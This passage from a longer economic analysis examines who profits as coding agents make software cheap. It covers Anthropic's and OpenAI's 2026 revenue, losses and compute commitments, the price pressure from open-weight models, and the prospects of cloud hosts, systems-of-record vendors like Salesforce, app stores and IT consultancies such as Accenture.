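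### What customers pay for coding agents

Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and added its third-quarter results a week later. Revenue for the quarter was $17.0 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Customers who were already paying a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026) reports that most of the revenue came from token charges, and a smaller part from subscriptions.

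Estimates of revenue from coding alone come from the press and companies that track sales. Claude Code's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from about $2.5 billion in February 2026 to more than $14 billion in June, according to DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026). Growth then slowed sharply, and the data company TickerTrends put the figure at $15.1 billion on 10 August.

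Anthropic's total annualised revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to *不到一年增长超七倍，Anthropic年化收入突破650亿美元* (吕, 2026). Claude Code therefore brought in roughly 22 per cent of it. Coding's full share is probably higher, because the makers of other coding tools, such as Cursor, also pay to use Anthropic's models.

OpenAI's Codex had 20 million weekly users by August. Its user base had grown 20.8 per cent over the previous four weeks, while Claude Code's had grown 5.2 per cent. Claude Code may have already reached most of the developers who were easy to win over, or customers may have been switching to Codex. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic lost ground in the third quarter partly because users disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. User numbers are weak evidence of revenue, though. 虎嗅网 (2026), in *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude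 Code增速放缓*, points out that there is no public figure for how many Codex users are high-paying business customers.

### Why large revenue is not yet captured value

| | Anthropic, Q1 2026 | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 | OpenAI, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn | $10bn |
| Growth from the previous quarter | | 144% | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7bn | +$1.0bn | −$0.6bn | −$10.9bn |
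| Profit or loss per dollar of revenue | −35 cents | +8 cents | −3 cents | −$1.09 |

The figure for OpenAI's revenue comes from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, and the figure for its loss comes from GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). These are press reports, so OpenAI may define operating loss differently from Anthropic.

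Anthropic is much closer to making a profit than its net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 suggests. Most of that loss was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, which became more valuable as the company did. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same period. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing infrastructure in late 2025, but more than $2 by the second quarter of 2026.

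Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss had two main causes. The company took a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. It also spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. If that computing power had cost a third less, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion even with the donation charge. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out donations and pay in shares, fell from 19 to 15 per cent.

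OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Its revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026). But EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that total annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, and that quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below the company's projections. OpenAI's costs also cover ChatGPT and research, so Codex could be profitable on its own.

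A provider that spends more than it earns is passing value to its customers and suppliers, with investors covering the difference. The spending can be a sensible investment if it produces a lasting advantage. Suppose a provider spends $5 billion developing a model that then earns $2 billion a quarter above its running costs until rivals catch up. If that takes nine months, the provider earns $6 billion and comes out $1 billion ahead. If it takes six months, the provider earns $4 billion and loses $1 billion, even if its sales grew rapidly throughout.

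Anthropic has also committed years in advance to paying for computing power. It owes $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027, which is 86 per cent of its annualised revenue at the end of October 2026. That revenue was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). By Tully's figures, Anthropic cannot cancel about 70 per cent of its main computing contracts by value. The contracts should lower its costs if demand keeps growing, because they replace expensive short-term capacity. But if competition forced its prices down, revenue would fall and most of the bills would stay the same.

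### How open-weight models limit prices

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. Many companies can sell access to the same model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. A provider of closed models, such as Anthropic, can charge more only to the extent that its model is better.

Suppose an open-weight model costs $1 per task and succeeds 60 per cent of the time, while a closed model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Each failure costs $20 of a developer's time. The open model's expected cost per task is $9, which is $1 plus 40 per cent of $20. The closed model's is its price plus $4, so customers will pay up to $5 for it. If the open model's success rate rises to 75 per cent, its expected cost falls to $6 and the most the closed provider can charge falls to $2.

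If a failure costs $400 instead, the closed provider can charge up to $81 at the original success rates and $21 after the open model improves. Open-weight models therefore limit prices most on routine work, where mistakes cost little. This fits 吕's account that open-weight models are eroding the cheaper and middle parts of the market and forcing closed providers to compete for pricing power.

Anthropic's prices are already falling. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52 per cent instead of 47. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may be responsible, although a provider whose costs are falling can also afford to charge less. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to the October filing,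 customers' cost per task was 40 per cent lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. A customer would have to run 67 per cent more tasks on the new model to spend as much as before. So far, use has grown fast enough to outweigh the price cuts.

Whether coding agents count as a complement of cheap software is debatable. A company that pays $20,000 in model charges instead of $100,000 in wages gets its software for less, but those charges are part of the cost of writing it. Model providers' accounts support the claim that coding agents create a large new market, but do not yet show whether the providers will keep much of the value.

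### Cloud and application hosts

The companies that supply computing power more plausibly control a bottleneck. Computing and infrastructure made up more than half of Anthropic's expenses in the first nine months of 2026, and the high price of short-term capacity suggests that it is scarce. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft at $269 billion or more.

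Those three companies also control a route to customers. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through their cloud marketplaces (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), and the three companies compete with Anthropic for users. If Anthropic lost customers to Google's models, Google could gain as a rival and still collect payments as a supplier. But those payments depend on Anthropic being able to make them, and the commitments run until 2045.

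All this is AI spending in general. Anthropic needs computers to train its models and answer all kinds of requests, many unrelated to code. Supporting the argument about cheap software would require evidence that hosts are earning more from running the additional programs that agents write.

Hosting such programs probably costs little by comparison. The internal screen recorder mentioned earlier cost $50 a month to host, or $600 a year. If companies built a million tools like it, hosts would receive $600 million a year, less than 1 per cent of what Anthropic alone has promised to pay for computing by September 2027. Many scripts that developers write for their own organisations can run on computers the organisation already has, in which case hosts earn nothing.

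A cloud host's total growth combines revenue from AI services with revenue from any extra hosting that cheap code brings. Microsoft reported that revenue from its Azure cloud business grew by 33 per cent in the quarter to March 2025, and attributed 16 points of that to AI services. The other 17 points came from ordinary cloud services, but they don't measure the effect of cheap code, because coding agents had only just appeared and companies had been moving their existing systems to the cloud for years. A useful test would compare customers who adopt coding agents with similar customers who do not, to see whether the adopters' spending on ordinary hosting rises faster.

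Smaller hosts that run finished applications may have more to gain, because they also sell security, monitoring and support. Drupal's founder argues on dri.es that cheap code could make customers less willing to pay for access to a program without reducing what they will pay for reliable operation. His company, Acquia, has sold that kind of service for nearly 20 years, but this isn't evidence that agents have increased demand for it.

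The accounts strongly support the claim that AI raises demand for computing power, but they do not yet show whether cheap code has increased paid hosting.

### Systems of record and the point of entry

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on the BG2 podcast in December 2024 that business applications were essentially databases with business logic on top, and that agents would take over the logic. Business logic means the rules a program applies to data, such as requiring a manager's approval for any discount above 20 per cent. Each application now contains its own rules, but an agent working across several applications could apply the rules itself and use each application only to store the results.

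If that happened, employees would instruct the agent and might rarely open the application. The company that supplied the agent would control the interface employees use, and customers could replace the underlying database with less disruption. Microsoft would benefit, since it sells agents that work across many applications. The weakness in Nadella's argument is that an AI model may apply a rule inconsistently. A bank that has to prove it followed its approval rules has good reason to keep them in the system of record, where they apply to every employee and agent.

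A vendor could lose seats if employees reached its software through an agent instead of logging in themselves. Suppose 100 of a customer's 200 employees only look up records. If they did this through one shared agent account, the customer could cancel half of its $120,000 annual subscription. If each of those employees makes 2,000 requests a year, the vendor would have to charge 30 cents a request to recover the lost $60,000. It could not collect that charge if the agent had already copied all the records to another database.

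Vendors therefore have a reason to restrict or charge for access to data, especially bulk copying. In May 2025, Salesforce changed the terms of Slack, its workplace messaging service, to stop other companies' software from copying and storing large numbers of messages. In March 2025, Celonis, which analyses data from business systems, sued SAP, one of the largest makers of such systems, alleging that it used fees and technical restrictions to keep customers from sharing their own data with outside companies. Vendors can also cite security, since an agent with unrestricted access could expose confidential records.

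Salesforce has since opened its main product to outside assistants on its own terms. On 2 December 2026 it introduced ChatGPTforce, a plug-in that lets employees use Salesforce's sales and marketing data in ChatGPT. According to Wheatley, they can plan a client meeting or update a list of likely sales by asking in ordinary language. The plug-in also connects to OpenAI's autonomous agents. Salesforce had already released similar connections for Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude.

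A customer's Salesforce permissions, workflows and controls still apply when employees use the plug-in. If a salesperson may see only their own clients' records, they should see only those in ChatGPT too. Salesforce gives up some control over where people work, but the rules about what they may do stay in its software. Nadella expected those rules to move to agents. If each employee still needs their own Salesforce account, Salesforce may also keep its per-user subscriptions.

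Connecting to three competing assistants also strengthens Salesforce's bargaining position, because no single one is essential to its customers. But if most of their employees came to prefer one assistant, its maker could demand better terms or steer customers towards a rival database.

Other vendors are competing to manage agents. According to The CODEW's *Enterprise Software Watch* (2026), Microsoft presents Agent 365 as a way to control agents built on rival platforms, including Salesforce, and Nadella says that 50 million agents are registered with it. ServiceNow calls its platform a control tower, while Workday and SAP are adding systems that identify and coordinate agents. The number of registered agents is a poor measure of income, and AI products still bring in a small share of these vendors' revenue. The CODEW adds that new pricing is slowing near-term growth at some vendors, including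 HubSpot and Adobe.

It is too early to tell whether systems of record support the argument. Vendors still control the data, but Salesforce's underlying growth has been slower than growth in total software spending. The contest is also mainly about agents that use software, so it would continue even if agents wrote no code.

### App stores

App stores earn most of their fees by taking a share of what customers spend, traditionally 15 or 30 per cent in Apple's case, so a new app that nobody pays for brings in no commission. The number of new apps in Apple's store has roughly doubled since coding agents appeared, but total early use of new apps has stayed flat, so there is little reason to expect a matching rise in fees.

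Apple also charges developers $99 a year for membership. Its store has been adding about 50,000 to 70,000 more new apps a month than before. If each extra app came from a different new member, a year's worth would bring in about $59 million to $83 million in fees, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the annual revenue of Apple's services business, which includes the store and takes in more than $100 billion. The true gain must be smaller, because one member can publish many apps.

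Apple does not report its commission separately from its other services revenue. Even a clear rise in commission could come from demand for AI rather than from cheaper app development, because Apple also earns a share when someone subscribes to ChatGPT through an iPhone app. A rise in spending on new apps from small developers would be more informative. For now, flat use counts against the prediction that more apps will make stores more valuable, although the accounts alone are not enough to settle the question.

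### IT service and consulting firms

Cheap code could give service firms more work, because someone has to connect the new programs to a customer's existing systems. It could also reduce what they earn from each job. Suppose an integration project takes 10,000 hours at $100 an hour, or $1 million. If agents halve the hours and the hourly rate stays the same, the firm has to sell twice as many projects to earn the same revenue. A firm that charges a fixed price could keep the saving until competitors offered to do the work for less.

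Accenture is one of the largest firms in the industry, and its results for the year to August 2025 provide a baseline from before most companies had adopted coding agents. Its bookings, the value of the contracts it signed, were $80.6 billion, about 1 per cent less than the year before. It employed about 779,000 people, slightly more than a year earlier. Generative AI projects accounted for $5.9 billion of the bookings, or about 7 per cent. Those projects included helping clients adopt AI, so that figure overstates the demand that came from cheap code.

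These figures show no surge in integration work, but they end too early to contradict the prediction. If the prediction is right, integration bookings should have grown faster than customers' overall IT budgets since then. Headcount is a less reliable guide, because a firm whose staff use agents could complete more projects with fewer people. In that case, cheap code might benefit the firm's owners but not its employees.
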